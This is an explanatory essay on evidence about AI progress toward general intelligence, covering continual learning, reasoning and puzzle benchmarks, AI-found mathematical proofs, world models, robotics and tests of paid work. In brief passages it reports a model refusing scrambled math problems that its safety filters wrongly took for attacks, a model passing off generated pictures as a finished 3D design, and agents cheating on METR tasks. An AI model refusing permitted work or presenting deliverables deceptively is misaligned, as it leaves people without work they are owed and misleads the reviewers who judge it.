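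With 3 billion weights, this model predicted a text of 128,000 tokens slightly better than a standard model that could look back at all of it, and it ran 2.7 times as fast. But when the researchers hid a passkey in the text, it found the key only 6% of the time, compared with 99% for the standard model. Its weights had kept the gist of the text but lost the details.

What a model learns through such training still does not last from one job to the next. *Nested Learning* (2025), a paper from Google, points out that it disappears once the text is removed. The paper proposes a chain of memory blocks that change at different speeds, so that a slow block might still hold what a fast one has overwritten. The amount of computation is another difficulty. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025) calculates that updating all the weights once on a text of 100,000 tokens takes about as much computation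 as writing 120,000 tokens.

The broadest comparison, *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), tested eight methods on one model with 8 billion weights. In one experiment, the model learned to use software tools, then to answer financial questions, and then to answer biology questions. GEPA, one of the methods, leaves the weights alone and keeps rewriting the model's instructions. It raised the finance score by almost 40%, but nearly all of the gain disappeared during the biology stage, which shows that forgetting can happen in written instructions as well as in weights. Another method, SDFT, trains the weights while pulling the model's answers toward those of its previous version. It was the only method to finish at or above its starting level in all three subjects.

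The results were different when the task was to keep up with changes in Wikipedia. SDFT's score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. Reinforcement learning did better there, but it did badly at predicting share prices from company reports, where predictions are often right or wrong by luck. No method did well on every task. The experiments used one fairly small model with its reasoning mode turned off, so larger models might behave differently.

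### Learning on the job with frozen weights

Li and colleagues tested how much an agent can learn through its context and notes alone. They wrote 20 text games with hidden and often perverse rules, so knowledge from training is little help and sometimes misleading. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted, while hard work doesn't. Agents played each game five or ten times, and groups of 21 to 30 college students played the same games. The scores below are adjusted so that games can be compared.

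| Player | Best score | Average score | Gain from early to late attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, no memory of earlier attempts | 53.4 | 36.6 | −5.1 |
| Claude Opus 5, full record of earlier attempts | 60.9 | 48.2 | +11.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness | 81.8 | 62.3 | +27.1 |
| Best student in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | +21.6 |
| Top five students in each game | 75.1 | 47.1 | +17.1 |

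The model in the first two rows has the same weights, so the improvement comes from the memory. Claude Code improves the results further, partly because it lets the model run calculations and check a plan before acting.

Li and colleagues emphasize that the best student in each game outscored every agent, but they picked that student after seeing the results, whereas the agents' scores are averages over repeated trials. On average, the top five students had a lower best score than Opus 5 in Claude Code, so a typical student must have done worse still. Opus 5 also improved more from early to late attempts than the best students did. The top three students recovered better from setbacks, setting a new personal best right after a disappointing attempt 33% of the time, compared with 22% for the agents.

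In half of the games, the characters or the layout changed between attempts while the rules stayed the same. Some agents had remembered which actions worked without understanding why. In a game about choosing food for a king, a weak agent might keep picking the same position on the menu after the dishes had changed. Claude Sonnet 5 improved by 4.9 points per attempt when nothing changed but by only 2.2 when the characters or layout did. Opus 5's rate of improvement fell much less, from 4.1 points to 3.5.

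*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) resembles a career more closely than ten attempts at a game do. It has 120 sequences of five assignments, written by people in the relevant professions. In one sequence, an agent works for a team that makes computer chips. It compares two versions of a processor design, uses the resulting list of fixes to explain a faulty counter, adapts the fixes, checks their security, and writes a notice for customers. The agent keeps its notes throughout but must pass each assignment to reach the next. The best system, Opus 5 in Claude Code, passed 47.7% of the assignments and finished 28 of the 120 sequences, even with a second try after each failure.

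Those figures show that the work is hard, but not that the agent fails to learn. The agent passes an assignment only if it satisfies every item on a checklist that averages 27 items, and one failed assignment ends the sequence. Opus 5 passed 86% of the first assignments. An agent that passed later assignments at that rate, without learning anything, would finish only 47% of the sequences, and the later assignments are harder. The benchmark's creators acknowledge that measuring the value of retained knowledge would take a separate comparison with agents whose memory is reset. They also did not test GPT-6 or any later model.

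### How much experience learning takes

Even a model that never forgot anything might need too many examples to learn a job. Children hear between 100,000 and a million words a month, and at most 30 to 40 million by the age of three, according to *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026). *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) puts the total by age 13 at about 100 million. *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) estimates that developers train many current language models on 1 trillion to 10 trillion words. At a rate of 100 million words every 13 years, a child would need about 130,000 years to hear 1 trillion.

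The BabyLM Challenge is a contest to train the best language model on a child-sized amount of text, at most 100 million words in the main category. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) reports that some of the more than 30 entries in the first contest did well by training on shorter passages or by having a new model learn from one already trained. The second contest added a category for text with images, since children see what people are talking about. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports that no entry in that category beat the organizers' own models, so adding images isn't enough to make models learn as efficiently as children, at least with current methods. In the third contest, some entries beat the best methods of earlier years. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (2025) notes that extra computing power did not fully explain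 the results, so better methods can evidently get more out of the same text. But *Baby Scale* (2026), which trained models on transcripts of what individual children heard, found that as the data grew, the models improved reasonably well at grammar but less well at meaning and knowledge of the world.

Frank suggests that children need so little because they get better at learning. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler can hear "ibex" a few times at the zoo and repeat it the next day. Frank fitted a formula to parents' reports on the vocabulary of 1,841 children, in which the odds that a child says a given word grow in proportion to age raised to a power, κ. If κ were 1, the odds would rise by 10% between 20 and 22 months. The lowest estimate of κ for any group of children was 10.6, which makes the odds 2.7 times as high over the same two months.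 When the formula used amount of text instead of age, κ was about 1 for small language models trained on up to 24 million words of speech to children.

That is a large difference, but some of it comes from growing up. A child's memory and processing speed improve in those years, and a child may understand a word long before saying it. Frank's evidence is also a statistical fit, not an experiment that changed what children heard.

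Learning within the context window complicates the comparison, because a large model can pick up an invented word from one explanation, much as the preschooler does with "ibex". Frank notes that this ability usually appears only after far more training text than any child hears. The model is therefore extremely inefficient if all its training is counted, but may be very efficient if only what it needs for the next task is counted. GPT-6 Astra, for instance, learned most levels of the ARC-AGI-3 games in fewer moves than the median person. The second way of counting seems fairer for judging a worker, since employers don't count a new employee's schooling as time spent learning the job. However, the model will need its word explained again in a new context window, while the preschooler will still know "ibex" next year.

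### Does AGI need a new way of learning?

Many researchers think AGI will require continual learning, which current systems lack. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called its absence a "huge huge problem" in 2025, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed, according to Transformer. In March 2026, Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik proposed a design that combines learning by observation with learning by trial and error, according to The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don’t learn on their own*. A third part of the design controls both kinds of learning, a job that teams of engineers do now. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has founded a company with Khurram Javed to build agents that never stop learning. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, they argue that the world is far more complex than any agent, so whatever an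 agent has learned needs constant correction. Sutton considers catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with a training method he and Javed already have.

The essay *Continual Learning* adds that storing experience is different from learning from it. A robot could keep a perfect record of which plants it watered and never get better at gardening. The essay cites GPT-5's score of zero for storing new memories and concludes that nobody can forecast AGI, because there is no progress in continual learning to extrapolate from. The games of Li and colleagues weaken that conclusion, because they measure improvement from experience and some agents improve much more than others.

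On the other side, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in 2025 that continual learning might be easier than it seems. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the company, predicted that someone would solve it "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Patel sets out the reasoning in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. The cost of training is spread over billions of sessions, so the important measure is how well a model learns within a session. An employee may need six months to become useful, but a large enough context window could hold those six months of experience. Retraining would supply general skills, just as it has solved many problems that once seemed to need new ideas.

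Patel doubts that this will be enough. Reinforcement learning works best where a developer can run thousands of attempts in identical copies of a task, as with software, but much real work doesn't allow that. For example, a thousand agents can't all practice on Amazon's checkout page. Patel also thinks AI companies are discarding their most valuable data, the experience their models gain while working.

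Over a few attempts at a game, context and notes already do a good deal of what continual learning is supposed to do. Whether they could do so over months is an open question, and a long enough experiment could answer it. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) gives the basic measure:

gain from experience at time t = performance with accumulated experience − performance after a reset

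An experimenter could give several copies of one model and a group of newly hired people the same job for six months. One copy would start fresh every morning. Others would have the full record, their own notes, or monthly retraining on their own work, and one would update its weights every day. Each week, all of them would face new cases and a test of their older skills. If the copies with records, notes or monthly retraining kept increasing their lead over the fresh one for as long as the people kept improving, AGI would not need a new way of learning. If they leveled off after three weeks while the people kept improving, AGI would need something more. The copy with daily updates would then help show whether existing methods, such as sparse memory, could provide it or whether someone would have to invent a new one.

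## Evidence on reasoning, invention and the physical world

Even a model that kept learning for months on the job would be limited if it could only imitate. Critics often say that language models recombine patterns from their training data without reasoning, can't originate ideas, and don't understand causes or physical objects. In a 2025 lecture, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called them "deeply flawed imitators", according to R&D World, and said they often have trouble with things unlike those they were trained on. El País' *Repensando las matemáticas en la era de la inteligencia artificial* (January 2026) says that such systems fail grotesquely outside what they have learned.

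### Small changes to familiar problems

A model that has only memorized how a type of problem usually goes should make mistakes when the problem changes in a way that wouldn't trouble a person. In 2024 Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested this with GSM-Symbolic, a set of variations on 100 grade-school word problems. Some variations added a clause that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Adding a single clause like this cut accuracy by as much as 65%.

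The models apparently subtracted because numbers in such positions usually need subtracting, which was good evidence of shallow pattern matching. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (August 2026) reused the same 100 problems. This time irrelevant material caused a collapse only in GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, and the stronger models mostly coped with changes of wording and format.

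Models still lose some accuracy when harder problems are disguised in stranger ways. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) took questions from the AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest, and scrambled the text in 13 ways, such as reversing the word order or interleaving two problems letter by letter. They told the model how to undo the scrambling, except when the only change was a double negative. GPT-5.4 lost an average of 3% of its accuracy and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%, while two smaller models with downloadable weights lost about half. Claude 4.6 Opus lost 52%, but mainly because it refused to answer. The researchers suspect that its safety filters wrongly flagged the scrambled text as an attack.

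Some of the remaining errors have more to do with reading than with mathematics. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 99% of the 2024 problems when the text snaked back and forth across a grid, but only 65% when the same text snaked up and down. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) gives examples of subtler edits to olympiad problems that lowered the accuracy of frontier models in July 2026. Its methods include expert edits that exploit unstated mathematical conventions. These are selected examples, so they show that the weakness exists but not how common it is.

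### Longer and longer puzzles

Another way to test reasoning is to keep the rules the same and make the problem bigger. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg for temporary placement and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with n disks takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the minimum number of moves.

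Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested the reasoning models of early 2025 on the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles. On the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks (31 moves) and began to fail at around eight (255 moves), and its accuracy fell to zero with more disks. Near the point of failure, the models also started to write less reasoning, although they were well below their output limits. Supplying the solution method in the prompt didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed a general ability to solve problems.

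*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) objected that the test had measured whether models would write out long lists of moves. When asked instead for a short program that prints the solution, similar models were highly accurate with 15 disks, which take 32,767 moves. These tests were preliminary, and the models could have memorized the program, since many textbooks print it. But an employee who needed 32,767 moves would also write a program. The comment found a clearer fault in the river-crossing puzzle, in which pairs of people share a boat under rules about who may be left with whom. With a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, but the models were marked as failing those cases.

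The sudden drop in accuracy is also weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time, however tall the stack is:

| Disks | Moves needed | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |

This model's reasoning is equally good in every row, but its results collapse between eight disks and twelve. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) supports the idea that much of the difficulty lies in carrying out steps. In its version of the puzzle, a rule determines every move. When the move's number is written in binary, the position of the last 1, counted from the right, gives the disk to move. Move 12 is 1100 in binary, so the third disk moves. Shuffled disk labels prevented the models from reciting a memorized list. The models had nothing left to plan, but their accuracy still collapsed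 as the number of moves grew.

A small, steady error rate doesn't explain all the failures, however. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks but after move 100 with 10. It also failed the river crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that examples of larger river crossings are rare on the web. If they are right, these models depended heavily on having seen similar puzzles.

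Newer models can solve larger puzzles before they fail. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested six models on nine puzzles of increasing size. GPT-5 Pro solved about 80% of them and Gemini 3 Pro more than 70%, but both still broke down on the largest versions of some puzzles. Utsho and colleagues take an abrupt breakdown as a sign of pattern matching because they think real step-by-step reasoning would get worse gradually. The formula behind the table above, which their paper includes, shows why that doesn't follow. Their results also predate GPT-6 and the other models of autumn 2026.

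### New mathematics

Puzzles like these have known solutions. Since September 2026, AI systems have also solved problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades, which is a much better test of whether the systems can only repeat what they have seen.

The forced Navier–Stokes proof came first, and OpenAI's agents found it in less than four days. The mathematician Benjamin Antieau stressed that the agents had followed an approach others had spent years developing, according to La Opinión's *Por qué la IA podría reescribir las matemáticas tal como las conocemos* (2026). El Mostrador's *La IA podría reescribir las matemáticas como las conocemos* (2026) reports that Spain's Royal Mathematical Society named Diego Córdoba, Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng among those who had done the preparatory work.

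What a model added to earlier work is easier to see in the invariant subspace problem. When a globe spins, nearly every point on it moves, but the line through the poles stays where it is, and so does the plane of the equator as a whole. Mathematicians call such a line or plane an invariant subspace. The problem is whether every reasonably well-behaved transformation of an infinite-dimensional space called a Hilbert space leaves some smaller part of the space in place like this. On December 2, 2026, Anthropic published a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that constructs a transformation with no such part.

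Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) traces how Claude reached its proof. On November 5, while working on the invariant subspace problem, Claude read an OpenAI construction from October that had solved an easier version. That construction builds a transformation out of larger and larger finite blocks, and keeps the blocks apart with projections that commute with the transformation, meaning that the two can be applied in either order with the same result. Any such projection marks out an invariant subspace, so the construction could not settle the harder problem. Claude instead linked copies of the same block through small disturbances, and had a proof by November 14. A computer has checked every step, and Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026)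 confirmed that the statement the computer checked is the original problem.

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. The mathematician Terence Tao said in March 2026 that people prized such problems partly because solving them would need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that Tao had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published such a proof on November 20, 2026, written with Claude in 17 million lines of computer-checkable code. Even a tiny error rate would ruin a proof that long if the errors went uncaught, but the computer checker catches them, a step the Hanoi tests did not allow for.

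Alpöge guided some of the work. thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes his account, in which he combined two ideas in a simplified setting and found the corresponding real problem, after which Claude "far outpaced" him. One of Claude's suggestions was to handle a sum over the numbers up to X with a chain of √X theta lifts, which turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another. A sum up to a trillion would need a million lifts in a row.

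Mathematicians don't yet know how original the November proof is. Jonathan Keating, of the University of Oxford, found many familiar ideas in OpenAI's October proof of a weaker statement, but at first glance the November proof seemed to him to have "completely different ingredients". His colleague James Maynard thought it too early to tell how much of the November proof was a conceptual breakthrough and how much used existing techniques, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Maynard also noted that no person fully understands the proof yet.

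At least in mathematics, models can produce answers that aren't close to any in their training data. Their proofs could still be called recombination because they are built from older concepts, but nearly all proofs by people are built that way too. If "recombining patterns" includes finding an argument that experts had missed for 167 years, then being able only to recombine patterns isn't much of a limit.

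These systems also did more than try possibilities faster than people can. Checking cases one by one cannot show that a transformation preserves none of infinitely many subspaces, or that the Riemann hypothesis holds for infinitely many cases, so both results needed an argument. Fast checking may partly explain an earlier result. In July 2026, Claude found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which says that functions of a certain kind can always be reversed. The mathematician Andrew Blumberg said this was exactly what he would expect of AI, because there are a lot of polynomials and machines are good at checking them, according to The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery*.

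### Choosing the question

People had posed all of these problems long before a machine solved them. Critics can therefore fall back on the narrower claim that models can answer hard questions but can't find ones worth asking, or judge ideas that have no checkable answer.

About 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, came close to this view in an open letter. El Colombiano's *Resuelve las matemáticas, resuelve todo* reports their argument that solving famous problems is a sign of new ideas and methods worth studying, and was never the goal itself. Much of a mathematician's work is building concepts. Before anyone had thought of negative numbers, for instance, "three minus five" had no answer, however skilled people were at subtraction. Hindustan Times reports that it is still unclear whether AI can do this kind of work. Mohammed Abouzaid, of Stanford, said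 in September that AI had widened the range of what people can prove but not the range of ideas they can explore. The same month, Goertzel told Musser that GPT-6 Astra lacked a creative spark and did only things he could do himself, though faster.

Both men spoke before the Riemann proof. A proof of that length requires its author to pose thousands of smaller questions, and Claude evidently chose some very good ones. But those questions had a clear purpose, and the checker would eventually show whether the answers fitted together. No checker can establish that a new definition will still be useful in 20 years, and a training program can't easily reward a model for producing such a definition.

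Researchers could test the narrower claim by asking models and mathematicians to propose questions in the same field, hiding who wrote each one, and counting how many from each group specialists had taken up after five years. This would be slow, but fairer than asking whether a machine is creative.

For AGI, the everyday form of this ability probably matters more than the mathematical one. Very few people have founded a branch of mathematics, so a machine doesn't need to do so to match people in general. But a school principal has to decide which of a dozen complaints points to a real problem, and is never told the right answer. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that models will solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

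### Causes and world models

Critics argue that a language model, like someone who can only observe, cannot be sure what causes what, because its training text records which things go together. For example, a barometer falls before a storm, but pushing its needle down won't bring rain. Someone who moved the needle would soon find this out, but someone who only watched barometers and the weather could not be sure of it.

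However, text also contains many reports of what happened when people intervened, and models can now act as well as read. An agent fixing a program can change one line, run the program again and see whether the fault disappears. The models that mastered the ARC-AGI-3 games had to find out what each key did by trying it. Models can therefore discover causes by experiment, at least where the same action reliably has the same effect.

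Physical understanding is a separate matter. A world model, in the sense that matters here, is something inside a system that predicts what will happen next from the present situation and a possible action:

next situation = f(present situation, action)

A robot with a good world model can plan without physically trying each action and risking damage. It predicts what would happen if it pushed a glass left, pushed it right or picked it up, then takes the action with the best predicted result. A chess engine has a perfect world model of chess because the rules determine the position after every move, but nobody has written down such rules for a kitchen.

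Yann LeCun argues that predicting text will never produce a good model of the physical world, and in 2024 he supported this with a rough calculation. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and if the optic nerves carry 20 million bytes a second, the child has taken in about 10^15 bytes through the eyes. A large language model of the time was trained on about 2 × 10^13 bytes of text, roughly one-fiftieth as much. LeCun also thinks that predicting video pixel by pixel is the wrong solution, since nobody can predict how every leaf on a tree will move. He wants systems to predict an abstract summary of the scene, which can leave out the leaves and keep the car about to pass behind the tree.

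Counting bytes exaggerates the difference, because one moment of vision is nearly identical to the next. People blind from birth also understand solid objects very well, although they learn about them by touch. The leading models now train on images as well as text, so LeCun's comparison fits them less well than it fit the models of a few years ago.

Experiments with video have given LeCun's view some support. Psychologists test babies by showing them something impossible, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and is gone when the screen lifts, and measuring whether they look longer. Garrido, LeCun and colleagues adapted this test for AI systems in *Intuitive Physics Understanding Emerges from Self-Supervised Pretraining on Natural Videos* (2025). They showed each system pairs of clips, one possible and one impossible, and counted it right if its predictions were less accurate for the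 impossible one. V-JEPA, a system of the kind LeCun favors, was right 98% of the time on one set of clips. Systems that predicted pixels, and language models that could take in video, were closer to the 50% expected from guessing.

The success did not carry over to harder clips. On *IntPhys 2* (2025), which some of the same researchers built with more complex scenes, most models were back at about 50%, while people were nearly perfect. Minimal Video Pairs, another 2025 test, applies each question to two almost identical videos with opposite answers, and gives credit only if both answers are right. People scored 92.9%, the best openly available model scored 40.2%, and guessing would give 25%. So in 2025, models that could discuss physics fluently were often bad at judging physical events in video. These scores may not hold for the models of late 2026, since results on word problems changed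 greatly within two years.

### Robots

A robot has to act on its predictions, and the object it reaches for may slip. In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced *Gemini Robotics 2.5* and a proof of concept in which a humanoid robot picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate.

This was real work with real parts, so it is stronger evidence than a laboratory demonstration. But a factory removes many of the difficulties of the physical world. The parts are of known types, they arrive where the robot expects them, and the floor is kept clear. A success rate of 96% could also be too low for the job. If it applies to each part, a robot that handles 500 parts in a shift will fail about 20 times. Whether that is acceptable depends on how often human packers fail and who has to correct the mistakes.

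Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measured something closer to general ability in *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026). It put general-purpose language models in control of a simulated humanoid robot and gave them ten tasks. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. This is surprisingly good for a model that was not built to control robots, and it counts against the idea that such models have no usable knowledge of how bodies and objects move. But the success rate is far too low for tasks where a mistake could injure someone, such as carrying hot liquid.

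In the simulation, joints don't wear, falls do no damage, and cloth and liquids behave only roughly like real ones. Neither result shows how a robot would manage in an unfamiliar home, where a drawer might stick or a child might run past, or how long it could keep going without help. The results also provide little evidence about the manual know-how that Dreyfus thought machines would lack.

Whether AGI requires physical skill depends on the definition. The coffee test, Nilsson's employment test and Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence all require it, as does OpenAI's charter on a plain reading, but the definitions of Google and of Hendrycks and colleagues don't. According to R&D World, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, now describes AGI in terms of intellectual tasks that people do on a computer, a standard that a system could meet without physical skill.

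## How AI systems perform at paid work

Researchers can give a person and an AI system the same computer work and compare the results. These comparisons are relevant to the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, which is based on economically valuable work. The same models appear close to professional level in some comparisons and far below it in others, partly because some tests use much tidier tasks than people get at work.

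### How long a task an AI can finish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rates the difficulty of a task by how long a skilled person takes to do it. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can. For most tasks, METR then takes the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. For times of one, two and four hours, the geometric mean is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, or two hours.

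An AI agent then attempts each of more than a hundred tasks six times, and reviewers check for runs in which it passed by cheating. Finally, METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains. One way to write the curve is:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, b determines how steeply the agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. The horizon is measured in human working time, not the agent's. When agents succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people.

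For an agent with a horizon of 8 hours and a b of 1, the curve gives these results:

| Time a person needs | Agent's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 94% |
| 2 hours | 80% |
| 8 hours | 50% |
| 32 hours | 20% |

The 80% horizon is therefore a quarter of the 50% horizon. If the curve were flatter, with b = 0.6, the 80% horizon would be about 48 minutes.

Compounding errors are one reason for the difference. An agent that is 99% reliable at each step has an 80% chance of completing 22 steps, a 50% chance of completing 69 and only a 37% chance of completing 100. Halving the error rate to 0.5% doubles the number of steps the agent has a 50% chance of completing, from 69 to 138. If developers keep halving the error rate at regular intervals, that number will keep doubling at the same intervals.

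Bad luck at one step or another doesn't explain all the failures, though. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third, so trying again could help only with the rest.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. By early 2026 the test was nearly too easy to measure the best models. In January, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but Claude Opus 4.6 still solved some of the hardest ones. According to Understanding AI, METR's confidence interval for that model was 5 to 66 hours. METR has warned since May that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. METR's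 next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November and used much longer and more open-ended tasks.

Witkin's *Against the METR graph* objects that METR timed a small, biased sample of its own peers on contrived tasks. A computer can score every task automatically, few tasks punish mistakes, and none involves working with anyone else. METR acknowledges much of this, and also says that its times are realistic for a new employee or a freelancer who doesn't know the project. Someone who has maintained the same program for years might need far less time, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that an AI can do an experienced employee's full day of work.

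### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests AI systems on freelance projects that clients paid for. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the benchmark has 240 projects from 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis. Scale AI, which developed it with the Center for AI Safety, reports that the median project took a professional about 11.5 hours and was worth $200. Human evaluators compare the AI's files with the professional's and decide whether a client would accept them. The automation rate is the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's.

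The best agent had a rate of 2.5% when the index came out. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% (about 38 of the 240 projects) for Claude Fable 5. These results don't cover GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, so the best current rate may well be higher.

Each agent had a desktop computer with more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project. A second agent criticized its work until it approved the work or the project reached its spending limit, which was $150 for Fable 5. If every Fable 5 project had reached that limit, each acceptable one would have cost about $950, nearly five times the median price. The actual cost was lower because most projects finished within the limit, but that figure excludes the cost of checking which projects were acceptable.

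It can be hard to tell whether an AI system has done a job well. One client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture, but it had made the picture with an image generator, and its 3D model was crude and untextured. An evaluator had to open the 3D model to discover this. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and calibrated it on older AI models, but the judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators accepted 6.25%.

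A time horizon, which is a single number of hours, describes the models' abilities fairly well for software tasks but not for remote work in general. On these projects, the models were no less successful on work that takes people longer. For example, they still cannot transcribe music, which a skilled professional can do quickly, but they can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours.

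### Office work

OpenAI's GDPval covers more conventional desk jobs. According to Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026) in *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, its tasks come from people in 44 occupations, less than 5% of the total, within sectors that each produce more than 5% of American GDP. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents. They expect higher scores to go along with greater usefulness, but consider the tasks too self-contained for a high score to show that an AI could take over a whole profession.

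Newer tests focus more on completing work from start to finish. The descriptions in this table are based on Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, and the scores are from OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*.

| Test | Work | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Best rival listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam | realistic office tasks | 53.6% | 59.3% | 55.5% (Claude Opus 5) |
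| AutomationBench | workflows with many steps | 18.1% | 41.4% | 31.4% (Claude Fable 5.1) |
| OSWorld 2.0 | operating a computer | 65.7% | 72.6% | 70.2% (Claude Opus 5) |

The AutomationBench score more than doubled in one model generation, but Astra still falls well short of full marks on all three tests. The OSWorld figure covers the tasks that work without internet access and includes credit for partly finished tasks. Partial credit is reasonable for measuring progress, but less so for deciding whether an agent can work unsupervised, because if it updates nine of ten customer records correctly, someone still has to find the one it got wrong.

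Large jumps on particular tests don't necessarily mean sudden change across the economy. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) used more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of AI's performance on over 6,000 text-only tasks. It found broad, continuous improvement and little sign of AI suddenly mastering one narrow group of tasks after another.

### Assignments inside companies

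Testing agents on a company's own work is more realistic. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tried six models on tasks from its own staff. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met Epoch's standard for an employee, even though Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra rank highest on its general index of ability.

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reported on how AI agents perform in the company's own research. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, agents completed 46% of assignments that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For assignments of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing the software that serves models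 to users.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used such data to estimate the length of real tasks that agents complete 80% of the time. The estimates were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous assignments and faulty tools. METR's chart gives about 4 hours at 80% for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from early 2026, and extrapolations to newer models are higher.

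The two sets of figures don't measure quite the same thing. OpenAI's researchers know their own systems, so a job that takes one of them 16 minutes might take METR's contractors much longer. Naam reports estimates that this difference could be as much as tenfold, but the figures projected from METR's data are 33 times as high as OpenAI's and 41 times as high as Google's. The rest of the gap is probably because real assignments are messier. They can be vague, they depend on other people's half-finished work, and no program can check whether the agent has succeeded.

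### Faster coding and finished products

An agent that can't finish an assignment alone may still speed up the person responsible for it. In a pilot experiment, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours to make the same training script run faster. The people with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast. However, the experiment covered only one task, and a program can measure a script's running time exactly.

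TechRadar reports that coding agents at OpenAI have cut the time it takes to test an experimental tool from several days to one. OpenAI also recorded more research activity, but that doesn't establish that its science is advancing faster.

Checking the agents' work takes up some of the time they save. They often need close supervision because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a person considerable effort to correct. They also struggle to plan experiments and exercise research judgment, so people still do much of that work.

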